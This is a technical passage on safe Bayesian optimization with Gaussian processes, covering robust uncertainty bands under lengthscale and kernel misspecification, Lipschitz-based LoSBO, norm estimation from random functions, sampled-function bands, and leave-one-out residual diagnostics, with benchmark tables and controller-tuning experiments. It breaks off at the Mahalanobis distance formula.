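Averaging over lengthscales gives little weight to a dangerous one if its probability is small. A user can instead build a band that is valid for every lengthscale in some range. Researchers have proved bounds of this kind for a range of lengthscales, for a kernel the user knows only approximately, and for a function slightly outside the kernel's RKHS. Most of the proved bounds are too wide for a safe optimizer, so researchers tend to drop parts of the formula in experiments, and the guarantee no longer holds. Some optimizers with proven performance find the right lengthscale as they run, but they learn from tests that a safe algorithm has to avoid.

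### A box of plausible lengthscales

Capone and colleagues assume that the true hyperparameters come from the user's hyperprior and that the function is a draw from the GP with those hyperparameters. They build the band in three steps.

The first step is to find a shortest lengthscale $\ell'_i$ and a longest lengthscale $\ell''_i$ for each input. These define a box, and the method uses the smallest box that contains the true lengthscales with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$.

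The second step compares standard deviations across the box. For every lengthscale vector $\ell$ in it, they prove

$$\sigma_{\ell}(x) \le \gamma\,\sigma_{\ell'}(x), \qquad \gamma^2 = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\ell''_i}{\ell'_i}.$$

The proof compares the kernels at each frequency. After multiplication by $\gamma^2$, the kernel with the shortest lengthscales contains at least as much of every frequency as any other kernel in the box, so a GP with the scaled kernel is at least as uncertain everywhere.

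The third step deals with the prediction. The band is centred on the mean $\mu_0$ from a working lengthscale, usually the maximum likelihood estimate, while the correct lengthscale would give a different mean. The two differ by at most $2\gamma\,\sigma_{\ell'}(x)\,\|y\|/\sigma_n$, where $\|y\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. The complete bound is

$$|f(x) - \mu_0(x)| \le \gamma\left(\beta + \frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma_n}\right)\sigma_{\ell'}(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

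Here $\beta$ is large enough that, for any lengthscale in the box, the band is valid with probability $1-\rho$ if that lengthscale is correct. The bound then holds with probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$, or about 90% if $\delta$ and $\rho$ are both 5%.

### Why the proved band is too wide

If the longest plausible lengthscale is four times the shortest, $\gamma$ is 2 for a function of one input. The Boston house price dataset has 13 inputs, so the same fourfold range for each input gives $\gamma = 2^{13} = 8192$.

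This factor is unnecessary with a squared-exponential kernel. Capone and colleagues noticed that $\gamma = 1$ always sufficed in their experiments. This is because shortening the lengthscale of a squared-exponential kernel is equivalent to multiplying it by another squared-exponential kernel. By the Schur product theorem, the entrywise product of two valid covariance matrices is also valid, so this multiplication can never lower the posterior variance. The argument doesn't automatically apply to Matérn kernels.

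The other term, $2\|y\|/\sigma_n$, is worse. For 50 readings of size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 141, so the band extends more than 141 posterior standard deviations on each side of the mean, and more readings widen it further in these units. If the GP has a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean is never more than $\|y\|/\sigma_n$ posterior standard deviations from zero, whatever the kernel. The band extends at least twice that far, so it contains zero at every input. If the safety threshold is zero or higher, the complete bound therefore can't certify any input as safe, even one the engineer has measured a thousand times.

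Capone and colleagues point out that the user can replace this term with the actual difference between the means. The most direct method is to compute the lower bound for many lengthscales in the box and keep the lowest, which extends the rule of requiring safety under two lengthscales. This takes little computation for one or two inputs, but with 13 inputs and five values per lengthscale, it would require 1.2 billion models.

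If a fixed function is known to have norm at most $B$ for some lengthscale in the box, Bull's inequality implies that it has norm at most $\gamma B$ for the shortest lengthscale. The standard theorem then applies to a GP that uses the shortest lengthscale for both the mean and the standard deviation. The resulting bound has no $\|y\|$ term, but it does depend on $\gamma$, and the GP's prediction may be poor.

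### What is left in practice

In their experiments, Capone and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, dropped the term with $\|y\|$, and used a band of $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations. They kept only the theorem's standard deviation, computed with the shortest lengthscales in the box, and placed the band around the usual prediction.

Even this reduced version can lower the risk substantially. In the example with one exact reading of 1, the model with a working lengthscale of 4 and $\beta = 2$ certified inputs up to a distance of 1.89 from the reading, where the risk was 43% if the true lengthscale was 1. Using the standard deviation for lengthscale 1 and the mean for lengthscale 4 reduces the certified distance to 0.53 and the risk to 4%. The risk still exceeds 2.3% because the mean is too optimistic.

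The controller near instability shows the advantage of these bounds over averaging. Lengthscales of 1 and 0.4 had posterior weights of about 0.91 and 0.09, and averaging over them led the algorithm to certify a gain whose cost was twice the limit. A 95% box has to include both lengthscales. With $\beta = 2$, the lower bound on the safety margin at that gain is $2.56 - 2 \times 2.42 = -2.28$, so the algorithm rejects it. The true margin, −5.28, is still below this lower bound. The algorithm also rejects the gain of −1.05, which is safe.

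This protection depends on the hyperprior. If the engineer had given the shorter lengthscale a prior weight of 30% instead of 50%, its posterior weight would have been about 4%, and a 95% box could have left it out. The posterior can also be wrong even when the hyperprior is reasonable. In the narrow-bump example of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the hyperprior favoured short lengthscales, but most of the posterior probability moved to lengthscales far longer than the true one. Even the band averaged over that posterior missed the function, and a box built from the same posterior could easily have excluded the true lengthscale.

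### Benchmarks and a robot arm

The table shows how many test values fell outside the band in the benchmarks of Capone and colleagues.

| Data set | Training points | Ordinary GP | Fully Bayesian GP | Box bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
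| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | not run | 1% |

With a band this narrow, even a perfect model would miss at least 16% of these noisy values. By that standard, 19% on the small Boston set is close to the best one could expect, and 8% on the robot arm is a large improvement. On the larger Boston set, however, the box bound missed more than twice as often as a correct model would. A likely reason is that the box shrinks as data accumulate, whether or not any lengthscale in it describes the function well.

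The test with the least data was a control problem in which Capone and colleagues fitted three GPs to 10 measurements from a simulated robot arm with one link and a motor. Their controller corrects errors more strongly where the band is wide. They wanted the arm to follow its target with an error of at most 1, and ran 100 simulations from random starting positions. The published median and upper and lower decile curves stay within this limit with the box bound, but not with the ordinary or the fully Bayesian GP.

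The full theorem would guarantee this result with probability $(1-\delta)^3(1-\rho)^3$, or 74% if both are 5%, but it doesn't apply to the reduced band. A wide band also suits this task because its only drawback is stronger control action, whereas the same width in SafeOpt would shrink the safe set.

### The price in width

Violation rates alone can't show whether a bound is useful, because a wide enough band is never violated. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023), a follow-up with two of the same authors, also reports the widths. It compares the box bound with a new method on three data sets, this time aiming for bands that contain everything.

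| Data set | Box bound, misses | Box bound, width | New method, misses | New method, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.02% | 28.3 | 0.38% | 1.2 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.65% | 24.1 | 0.40% | 1.7 |
| Wine quality | 0.10% | 24.8 | 0.07% | 4.7 |

The new method achieves similar miss rates with bands 5 to 24 times narrower. It fits one set of hyperparameters for the prediction and a separate set for the band. It chooses the second set by holding out some of the data and looking for the narrowest band that contains the desired share of the held-out points.

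Its guarantee differs in kind and is much weaker for safety. If new data come from the same distribution as the held-out data, the share of values below each limit is within $1/(N_{\mathrm{cal}}+1)$ of the intended share, where $N_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the number of held-out points. With 20 measurements, five of them held out, a lower limit that should fail 2.5% of the time could fail 19% of the time. The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, whereas a safe optimizer deliberately tests at the edge of its data. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes the second set of hyperparameters is fixed before the method sees the held-out data, but the method tunes them on those data. On seven benchmark data sets, the coverage was still about as accurate as that of simpler methods.

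The second set of hyperparameters isn't always more cautious. In one optimization test, Capone and colleagues found that the method gave longer lengthscales than maximum likelihood, because the ordinary band was wider than the held-out data required. A safe run would have to rely on those data representing the region it hasn't visited.

### A kernel known only approximately

In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues considered a fixed function from the RKHS of an unknown kernel $\tilde k$, with a known norm bound $B$. The user's kernel $k$ differs from $\tilde k$ by at most $\tilde\varepsilon$ for any pair of inputs. They prove a band of the form

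$$|f(x) - \mu_N(x)| \le \tilde\beta_N\sqrt{\sigma_N^2(x) + S_N^2(x)} + C_N(x)\,\|y\|.$$

The term $S_N^2(x)$ allows for an error in the posterior variance. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, and the last term allows for the errors that a wrong kernel causes in the weights. The scaling factor $\tilde\beta_N$ also changes, because the formula adds $N\tilde\varepsilon$ to the GP's noise variance.

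The theorem covers any kernel error, including the wrong family, but even small errors make the band very wide. A squared-exponential lengthscale that is 10% off gives $\tilde\varepsilon = 0.07$. The coefficient $C_N(x)$ is at least $\sqrt{N}\,\tilde\varepsilon/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the GP's noise variance. For 50 readings of size 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the last term alone is at least 350.

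Fiedler and colleagues tested a larger error, giving the GP a lengthscale of 0.5 for functions generated with a lengthscale of 0.2. They generated 50 functions and simulated 10,000 data sets of 50 readings for each. The standard theorem's band exceeded its permitted failure rate for 2 of the functions when that rate was 10%, for 6 at 1%, and for 13 at 0.01%. The robust band never failed, but it was about 96 wide on average at the 1% level. The example functions they show have a norm of 2, so their values lie between −2 and 2, and a band 4 wide would contain them without any data.

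Their experiment also shows that a test can easily miss this problem. When they built the functions as weighted sums of kernel functions, a common method, they found none that broke the standard bound too often. They found such functions only when they used random combinations of the RKHS's basis functions.

They also claim that the standard theorem holds "without change" if the squared-exponential lengthscale is too short. That is too strong, because the norm can grow when the lengthscale shrinks. In their test, which shortened the lengthscale from 0.5 to 0.2, a norm of 2 could have risen to 3.2. The band still contained every function in every repetition, so it was evidently wider than necessary.

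### A function slightly outside the RKHS

Another approach is to keep the kernel fixed and bound how far the true function is from the kernel's RKHS. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that some function in the RKHS with norm at most $B$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true function at every input. A straight line with a hidden dip 0.1 deep would meet this assumption with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ if the line itself is in the RKHS and has norm at most $B$.

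The readings then contain an error of up to $\varepsilon$ each, in addition to the noise. Unlike noise, this error doesn't average out. They show that after $t$ readings it shifts the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ posterior standard deviations. Adding $\varepsilon$ once more for the distance between the two functions gives a band for the true function:

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \left(\beta_t + \varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\right)\sigma_t(x) + \varepsilon.$$

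With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 20 readings and $\lambda = 0.01$, the scaling factor grows by 4.5. At an input measured 20 times, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the shift is at most 0.1 and the total allowance is 0.2. Where the standard deviation is close to 1, the formula allows for a shift of 4.5, or 45 times $\varepsilon$.

That is often far too much, because measurements with almost no weight in a prediction can't shift it much. A user can compute a tighter limit by multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is close to zero far from all data, but it can exceed 1 when a smooth model extrapolates. For example, a squared-exponential GP with a very long lengthscale and almost no noise extends three evenly spaced readings nearly like a parabola. At the next evenly spaced point, the readings have weights of about 1, −3 and 3, so errors of $\varepsilon$ in each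 can shift the prediction by up to about $7\varepsilon$.

Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, study the same kind of amplification for large data sets with random inputs. In general, the amplification can grow with the square root of the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent features the data can resolve. They prove that it grows only logarithmically for some kernels of one input, including periodic Matérn kernels. Ordinary squared-exponential and Matérn kernels on a bounded domain don't automatically meet the conditions for this result. The result also requires inputs drawn independently from one distribution, and SafeOpt's inputs are not.

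Both papers also bound cumulative regret. Bogunovic and Krause prove that over $T$ rounds, misspecification adds at most a penalty of order $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, where $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain, and that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of order $\varepsilon T$ in general. Maran and Szepesvári remove the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, up to logarithmic factors, under conditions on how the kernel behaves in small regions. Their algorithm splits the domain and fits a separate model in each part, so an error in one part does not distort predictions in the others.

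Safety requires a value for $\varepsilon$, which can't come from the data alone because the function may dip where nobody has measured it. Optimization alone doesn't require this value. A second algorithm by Bogunovic and Krause achieves nearly the same regret when $\varepsilon$ is unknown. It repeatedly measures the most uncertain inputs and uses bands that may be invalid to discard inputs that look worse than others. It may discard the best input, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good. A safe optimizer can't rely on invalid bands in this way, because they can lead it to test an unsafe input.

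### Optimizers that correct the lengthscale as they go

The difference between regret and safety also applies to methods for unknown lengthscales. Berkenkamp and colleagues' shrinking-lengthscale optimizer starts with a lengthscale as long as the whole domain and a norm bound of 1, then changes both slowly enough that the search still converges.

The theorem divides a run into two phases. In the first, the model may still exclude the true function, so the band may not contain it. The optimizer may then lose up to $2B$ of reward per round, possibly the function's entire range. Because this phase ends, the average loss still tends to zero.

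The first phase can last longer than any safe run. One schedule that satisfies the theorem divides the lengthscale by $\log t$ in round $t$ and multiplies the norm bound by $\log t$, in addition to correcting the bound for the shorter lengthscale. If the starting lengthscale is four times too long, the schedule corrects it after 55 rounds. If the true norm is 10, the theorem may not apply until about round 22,000. Berkenkamp and colleagues propose faster schedules for practical use that let the user choose how much extra regret to accept for exploration.

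This schedule would cause problems in SafeOpt both early and late in a run. Early on, the long lengthscale would certify distant inputs as safe. Because SafeOpt never lowers a lower bound, a bound that was too high in round 1 would stay too high even after the lengthscale became correct. Later, the lengthscale would keep shrinking past the true value, and new steps would become too short to make progress.

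Ziomek and colleagues fix the second problem for ordinary optimization. Their algorithm keeps the longer lengthscales when it adds shorter ones, each shorter by a factor of $e^{1/d}$, or 1.28 for a controller with four parameters. In each round it uses the lengthscale with the lowest current theoretical regret bound, which at first favours long lengthscales. It drops a lengthscale when the rewards collected with it fall too far behind those collected with the others. If the shrinking method's regret bound is $g$ times the bound for the best lengthscale, theirs is only about $\log g$ times that bound. But the algorithm drops a lengthscale that is too long only after choices made with it have turned out badly.

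The method of Margraf and colleagues optimizes a risk measure, the average outcome in the worst cases, and still learns in this order. It assumes that one of its candidate models is correct. It chooses each test using the most optimistic candidate, then adds that candidate's prediction error to a running total. It eliminates the candidate when the total exceeds what the candidate's own bands and the noise can explain.

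One test may be enough to eliminate a candidate if the result is far worse than the candidate's limit, but smaller errors take more tests. Suppose there are two candidates, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the permitted failure probability is 5%, and the true value at every tested input is worse than the optimistic candidate's limit by 0.1. If the noise averages out, eliminating that candidate takes 24 tests.

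A safe algorithm could instead certify an input only if it is safe under every surviving candidate. If the set included a correct candidate with a valid scaling factor, the band would be reliable from the first test. However, eliminating candidates would do little to speed up the search. Elimination removes models whose bands are too narrow, but a model with a very short lengthscale has bands so wide that almost no reading contradicts it. That candidate would survive and keep the safe set small for the whole run.

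## Safety guarantees that do not rest on a known norm or kernel

Bounds that allow for a range of kernels still need a norm bound, a hyperprior or a limit on how far the function lies outside the RKHS. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO) needs only limits on the function's slope and the measurement error, and it does not use the GP to decide what is safe. Other methods use randomly generated functions to estimate the norm or to construct the uncertainty band directly. These methods remove the need to guess a norm, but their guarantees hold only if the true function resembles the random ones.

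### A slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO in 2024. The user supplies a slope limit $L$, the same Lipschitz constant that the original SafeOpt uses, and a number $E$ that no measurement error exceeds. After a reading $y_{t-1}$ at $x_{t-1}$, the safe set becomes

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \left\{x \in D : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1}, x) \ge h\right\}.$$

To determine which inputs are safe, SafeOpt starts from the GP's lower bound, while LoSBO starts from the measured value minus $E$. LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which safe input to test next.

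Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the assumed Lipschitz constant $L$ is 3 and the bound $E$ on measurement error is 0.1. A reading of 1.0 means the true value is at least 0.9, so every input within a distance of 0.3 is safe. But if the function could actually fall at a rate of 4, its value at that distance could be as low as −0.3.

The safety proof is a short induction. The seed is safe by assumption. Suppose every input in $S_{t-1}$ is safe, and take a new input $x$ in $S_t$. The reading is at most $E$ above the true value, and the function falls by at most $L\,d(x_{t-1},x)$ on the way to $x$, so

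$$f(x) \ge f(x_{t-1}) - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h.$$

This guarantee is deterministic. If $L$ and $E$ are valid, every test is safe regardless of the kernel, lengthscale or scaling factor. The user can re-estimate the hyperparameters during the run, since a bad estimate can only make the search less efficient.

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no $E$ is strictly valid for it. If $E$ is three noise standard deviations, each reading has a 0.13% chance of being too high by more than $E$, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 tests is 2.7%.

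Fiedler and colleagues point out that the same proof works if $E$ varies with the input. It also works if the user replaces $L\,d$ with another continuous limit on how far the function can fall within a given distance. Such a limit can allow a very steep drop but not a jump.

A user may also want a larger $E$ than the proof requires. If an input's true value is just above the threshold, noise can push the reading below it, and the user may trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Setting $E$ to twice the largest possible error prevents this, because every newly certified input then has a true value far enough above the threshold that noise cannot push the reading below it.

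### LoSBO against SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO on the same kind of test functions as SafeOpt. Neither LoSBO nor SafeOpt with the correct norm tested an unsafe input. LoSBO failed to start in 0.018% of runs, compared with 30.4% for SafeOpt, and its final performance was 90.9%, compared with SafeOpt's 82.5%.

Fiedler and colleagues computed the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, so a violation was impossible. The absence of violations is therefore not evidence about safety in practice. The experiment measures how much exploration each rule allows when its assumptions hold.

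Part of LoSBO's advantage probably comes from the noise settings. The measurement error never exceeded 0.01, and LoSBO subtracted 0.02 from each reading. SafeOpt's GP used a noise variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1, which is ten times the largest possible error. With a signal variance of 1, the determinant formula then gives a band of about 1.03 on each side after one reading. A GP noise variance of 0.0001 would have given 0.14 and preserved the guarantee. SafeOpt might have done considerably better with a lower noise variance.

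LoSBO was also freer to choose its tests using $\beta = 2$, which would be too small for a safety guarantee on functions of norm 10. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that this overoptimism improved exploration. When they made the GP's lengthscale four times too long, LoSBO's performance appeared to suffer less than SafeOpt's.

### Is a slope limit easier to know?

A norm bound implies a slope limit. For a squared-exponential kernel with a signal variance of 1, any function with norm at most $B$ has a slope of at most $B/\ell$. A function with a modest slope can still lie outside the RKHS, so LoSBO assumes less about the function than SafeOpt's theorem does.

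LoSBO gains little from a slope limit derived from the norm. With $B = 10$, a lengthscale of 1 and no noise, that limit is $L = 10$, so a reading of 1 would certify inputs within 0.10 of the measured point. The GP band with $\beta = 10$ certifies almost the same distance. LoSBO's first step is longer only if the engineer knows a tighter slope limit than the norm implies.

Researchers disagree about whether engineers know such a limit. Stenger and colleagues say that finding an upper limit on $L$ is not trivial in practice. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that both $L$ and the noise limit are usually unknown, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating a norm. As with the norm, measurements alone can give only a lower limit on $L$.

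The argument for using $L$ is that, unlike the norm, it has a meaning outside the model. For example, an engineer can estimate how much a small change in a gain could plausibly increase a car's distance from its intended path. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and accept that practitioners must judge in each case whether the assumption is reasonable.

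In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car. Each constraint has its own slope and noise limits, and an input must satisfy every constraint. Each test was one lap with a new controller setting. The algorithm improved the controller without the car leaving the track or violating any other constraint. In simulation, it performed about as well as the version of SafeOpt for several constraints. They call the work the first real-world use of this type of algorithm. The experiment shows that engineers can choose workable limits for a system they know well, but one successful tuning task can't establish how often such limits are wrong.

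### The cost of a single slope limit

LoSBO uses one $L$ for the whole domain, so the steepest part of the function determines the step length everywhere. In the earlier example of a controller near instability, the safety margin is 3.51 at a gain of −0.5 and changes there by only 0.23 per unit of gain. Close to instability the slope grows without limit, so no $L$ is valid for all gains.

The guarantee still holds in this example if $L$ bounds the slope wherever the function is safe, because a continuous function has to pass through the threshold before it becomes unsafe. The steepest slope in the safe region is about 45, at its edge. With $L = 45$ and no noise, the reading at −0.5 certifies gains within 0.078 of that point, although the nearest unsafe gain is 0.49 away. A slope limit that varied across the domain would allow longer steps, but the engineer would have to know where the steep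 part begins.

Small steps slow the search more when there are more parameters. If four parameters each range from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 around a tested setting contains only 0.05% of the search space. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO also needs a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. Fiedler and colleagues therefore developed a variant that searches the balls around the tested settings directly. It did only slightly worse than LoSBO on functions of one parameter, and they also ran it on functions of up to ten parameters.

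No theorem guarantees that LoSBO will find the best reachable input. SafeOpt's proof relies on using the same band for safety and search, but LoSBO separates the two. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can fail to explore in some pathological cases, although they saw none in their experiments. For example, if the GP's upper bound is too low near the edge of the safe set, the algorithm may overlook an input there that would have certified new ones. The user can then increase $\beta$, which doesn't affect safety in LoSBO.

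### Estimating the norm from random functions

A user with no basis for choosing $L$ might prefer to estimate $B$ from the measurements. The norm of the posterior mean is easy to compute, but it tends to lie below the true norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, instead generate thousands of random functions of the form

$$\rho = \sum_{s=1}^{\hat N} \alpha_s\,k(\cdot, x_s).$$

A bound on the unknown norm can be estimated from random functions that fit the readings. Some of each function's coefficients $\alpha_s$ are chosen so that it passes through the readings, with an allowance for noise, and the others are drawn at random between $-\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$. The norm of each function is known, so the bound can be set to the average norm plus a margin that accounts for the finite number of functions. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required bound was 5.71 after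 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

Tokmak and colleagues' proof assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. The stated probability, 90% in their experiments, covers only the error from averaging over finitely many. If the true norm is above the average, generating more random functions doesn't help, because the margin shrinks and the estimate settles on a value that is too small. They acknowledge that some functions violate the assumption, especially those with a very large norm and few measurements.

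Their 2025 method replaces the average with a ranking. It assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. With 1,000 random functions, the true norm is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 norms. The method can discard the largest random norms, nearly 80 of them, and use the largest one left as its bound. The true norm exceeds this bound with a probability of about 8%, which is below the permitted 10% to allow for an unlucky sample of random functions.

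After a 1% allowance for measurement noise, the claimed safety probability for the whole run is 89%, with 99% confidence. But the proof has a gap where it extends the result from one round to the whole run. According to the proof, the method keeps the smallest estimate so far, so an estimate that is too low stays in use. The smallest of several estimates can fail more often than any one of them, but the proof still gives it a failure probability of 10%.

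### What the norm estimate assumes

Early in a run, the estimate depends mostly on how the user generates the random functions. In the 2025 experiments, a function of one input was a sum of 500 kernel functions with coefficients between −1 and 1. Before any readings, the average squared norm of such a function is $500/3$, so a typical norm is about 13. Doubling the range of the coefficients doubles the typical norm. For the 2024 example, which used 100 kernel functions, the same calculation gives a typical norm of 5.8, close to the 5.71 that the method required after five readings.

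Functions of norm 20 can pass through the same five readings, and the required bound would be 5.71 for them as well. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that their assumption imposes a prior on the function and that the method is therefore essentially Bayesian. They add that SafeOpt's fixed $B$ is prior knowledge too, and that their estimate at least changes with the data.

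The method underestimated the norm only twice in a test with 200 functions whose norms ranged from 1 to 10. This is well within the permitted 10%, but the conditions were favourable. The test functions were random sums of kernel functions, much like those the method generates, and the measurements came from random points across the whole domain, whereas a safe run would have measured only part of it.

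Tokmak and colleagues also tuned controllers with one to eight parameters for six simulated machines. They trained each controller in a simulator and then changed the physics, for example by adding wind for a lunar lander or lengthening the pole a cart had to balance. Their algorithm improved all six controllers without a safety violation. SafeOpt often violated the constraints when its assumed norm was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the norm was large. On a real Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances upright by turning a horizontal arm, the algorithm tuned two parameters in 30 rounds without an unsafe test.

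Some of this improvement comes from using local norms. Because functions are often roughest where a machine becomes unstable, the algorithm also estimates norms on small cubes around the tested inputs. The norm on a cube can be much smaller than the norm on the whole domain with the Matérn-3/2 kernel used in the paper, but in theory the two would be the same with a squared-exponential kernel, since any small region determines the whole function. The guarantee also requires the correct kernel, although one simulated example stayed safe with several wrong ones.

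### Bands from sampled functions

Tokmak, Karvonen, Schön and Baumann avoid the norm altogether in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. The user chooses a set of basis functions $\varphi_r$ and a probability distribution for their coefficients. The method then constructs a band in each round as follows:

1. Draw random coefficients and a random measurement error for every reading.
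2. Change the coefficients as little as possible so that the function passes through the readings minus those errors.
3. Repeat this $m$ times.
4. At every input, use the lowest and highest values of the $m$ functions as the lower and upper bounds.

The guarantee comes from treating the true function as one more draw from the same distribution. The true function leaves the band only if it is the lowest or highest of all $m+1$ functions at some input. If $s$ of the $m+1$ functions are lowest or highest somewhere, and the true function is equally likely to be any of the $m+1$, the probability that it leaves the band is $s/(m+1)$.

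The number of samples needed therefore depends on how many functions touch the edge of the band. On a grid of 1,000 inputs, up to 2,000 functions could touch it, one at the lower bound and one at the upper bound of each input. Keeping the failure probability below 10% with 99.9% confidence then requires 21,338 samples. In the paper's example, only 41 of these samples touched the edge, so the band was wider than necessary. A refined method first draws some samples, counts how many touch the edge, and draws a larger set if the guarantee isn't strong enough. It stopped with 674 samples, 28 of which touched the edge, and its band was narrower over most of the domain.

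The 10% limit applies to each round separately, as do the same group's scenario bounds for noise. Making it hold over a whole run of 20 rounds would probably take thousands of samples per round in this example. That is feasible between slow experiments, but it widens the band.

### Jumps and a real pendulum

The sampled functions don't have to be continuous. The user can allow jumps by choosing Haar wavelets, which are step functions of different widths, as the basis functions. The band between the sampled functions' highest and lowest values then allows for jumps too. In a demonstration with a function that jumps, the band contained the function after one reading and after fifteen. LoSBO can't handle this case, because no slope limit is valid across a jump. The standard confidence theorems don't cover it either when the kernel is continuous.

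The band protects only against jumps that the sampling model makes reasonably likely. The coefficient distribution determines the size of these jumps, and Haar wavelets make them more likely in certain places, such as the middle of the domain. The band can miss a drop if the controller becomes unstable somewhere else or if the drop is much larger than those in the sampled functions.

The method's hardware test also used a Furuta pendulum. Tokmak and colleagues tuned two feedback gains, with separate limits on the arm and pendulum angles. The basis functions were Matérn-3/2 kernel functions with a lengthscale of 0.01, on gains scaled from 0 to 1. In 20 rounds, the algorithm violated neither limit and found a controller with much smaller oscillations.

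The short lengthscale made the model cautious, since a reading gives almost no information about settings more than a few hundredths away. The coefficient distribution was less cautious. A standard deviation of 0.1 for each coefficient gives sampled functions a typical size of about 0.16 before any data. A pendulum that fell over completely would score about −2.4 on the paper's formula for the second constraint, which is roughly 15 times that size below zero. If the constraint values entered the model without rescaling, the model gave such a fall almost no probability. This error alone wouldn't lead to a dangerous setting far from the data being certified as safe, because the lower bound there would still be below zero. But it could matter near the edge of the safe set if the real function falls faster than any of the sampled ones.

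### Assumptions hidden in the samples

A large number of basis functions doesn't make the model general. The example with 21,338 samples used 1,000 cosines, but the one with the highest frequency completes only 2.5 cycles across the domain, so the sampled functions contain no narrow dips and drawing more of them would not add any. In an optimization run on the same function, all 30 tests were safe and the algorithm found the maximum, but the function came from the model.

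The proof also requires the sampled functions to have the right distribution after the data arrive. The second step of the procedure adjusts each function to fit the readings, but the resulting distribution generally differs from the Bayesian posterior. So the stated probability would not automatically follow even if the true function were drawn from the chosen prior. Tokmak and colleagues call the distribution a modelling assumption on which the guarantee depends, and they leave its robustness to errors for future work.

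An engineer with a good simulator may still find this assumption easier to work with than a norm bound. The engineer can simulate many plausible versions of the machine and check whether any of the resulting functions fall as steeply as the real machine's might. If none do, the engineer can change the model before the first test.

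## Detecting a wrong model before and during exploration

An engineer can check a GP model for errors by predicting each existing measurement from the others. This needs no new experiments but covers only the region already measured. Recording a prediction before every new test and comparing it with the result extends the check beyond that region, but 20 or 30 tests can reveal only large errors. Some algorithms also widen the confidence band automatically after an unsafe test, which limits how often such tests happen but can't prevent the first one.

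### Leaving out one measurement at a time

Suppose the software removes measurement $i$, predicts it from the rest, and repeats this for every measurement. With fixed hyperparameters, it doesn't need to fit the model again each time. If $C = K_t + \sigma_n^2 I$, the leave-one-out mean and variance are

$$\mu_{-i} = y_i - \frac{(C^{-1}y)_i}{(C^{-1})_{ii}}, \qquad s_{-i}^2 = \frac{1}{(C^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

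The variance includes the measurement noise. Dividing the prediction error by its standard deviation gives the standardized residual:

$$r_i = \frac{y_i - \mu_{-i}}{s_{-i}} = \frac{(C^{-1}y)_i}{\sqrt{(C^{-1})_{ii}}}.$$

If the model is correct, each residual has a standard Gaussian distribution, so about 95% of them should lie between −2 and 2.

The check detects the wrong lengthscale in the earlier example of a smooth bump, $f(x) = \exp(-x^2/2)$. In that example, a squared-exponential model with lengthscale 4 received exact readings at −2, 0 and 2, and was badly overconfident at $x = 1$. Without the middle reading, the model predicts 0.15 at $x = 0$ with a standard deviation of 0.17. The actual reading is 1, so the standardized residual is 4.9. The other two residuals are both −4.5. With the correct lengthscale of 1, none of the three exceeds 1 in absolute value. Three readings are enough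 to expose the error because they cover the whole bump.

### What patterns in the residuals reveal

In *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, Bastos and O'Hagan (2009) developed checks for GPs that stand in for slow computer simulations. The checks compare the GP's predictions with simulation runs that weren't used to fit it. Different errors in the model tend to produce different patterns of mismatch.

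| Pattern in the standardized errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One isolated large error | A local problem, which a few more runs nearby can clarify |
| Many large errors with no obvious pattern | The signal variance is too small |
| Large errors close to the original data | The lengthscale is too long |
| Very small errors close to the original data | The lengthscale is too short |
| Large errors of the same sign in one region | The prior mean is wrong, or the function behaves differently there |

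Standardized residuals that grow towards the edge of the data deserve particular attention in a safe run, because they suggest that the function is starting to change faster in the direction the algorithm would explore next. Predictions are less certain at the edge, but standardizing already allows for this, so a correct model has no larger standardized residuals there than elsewhere.

Errors can also be individually small but jointly implausible. Suppose the model gives two predictions a correlation of 0.9, and their standardized errors are 1 and −1. Neither is unusual, but the model expects them to have the same sign. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this. If $e$ is the vector of prediction errors and $V$ is their covariance matrix under the model, it is

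$$D = e^\top V^{-1} e.$$

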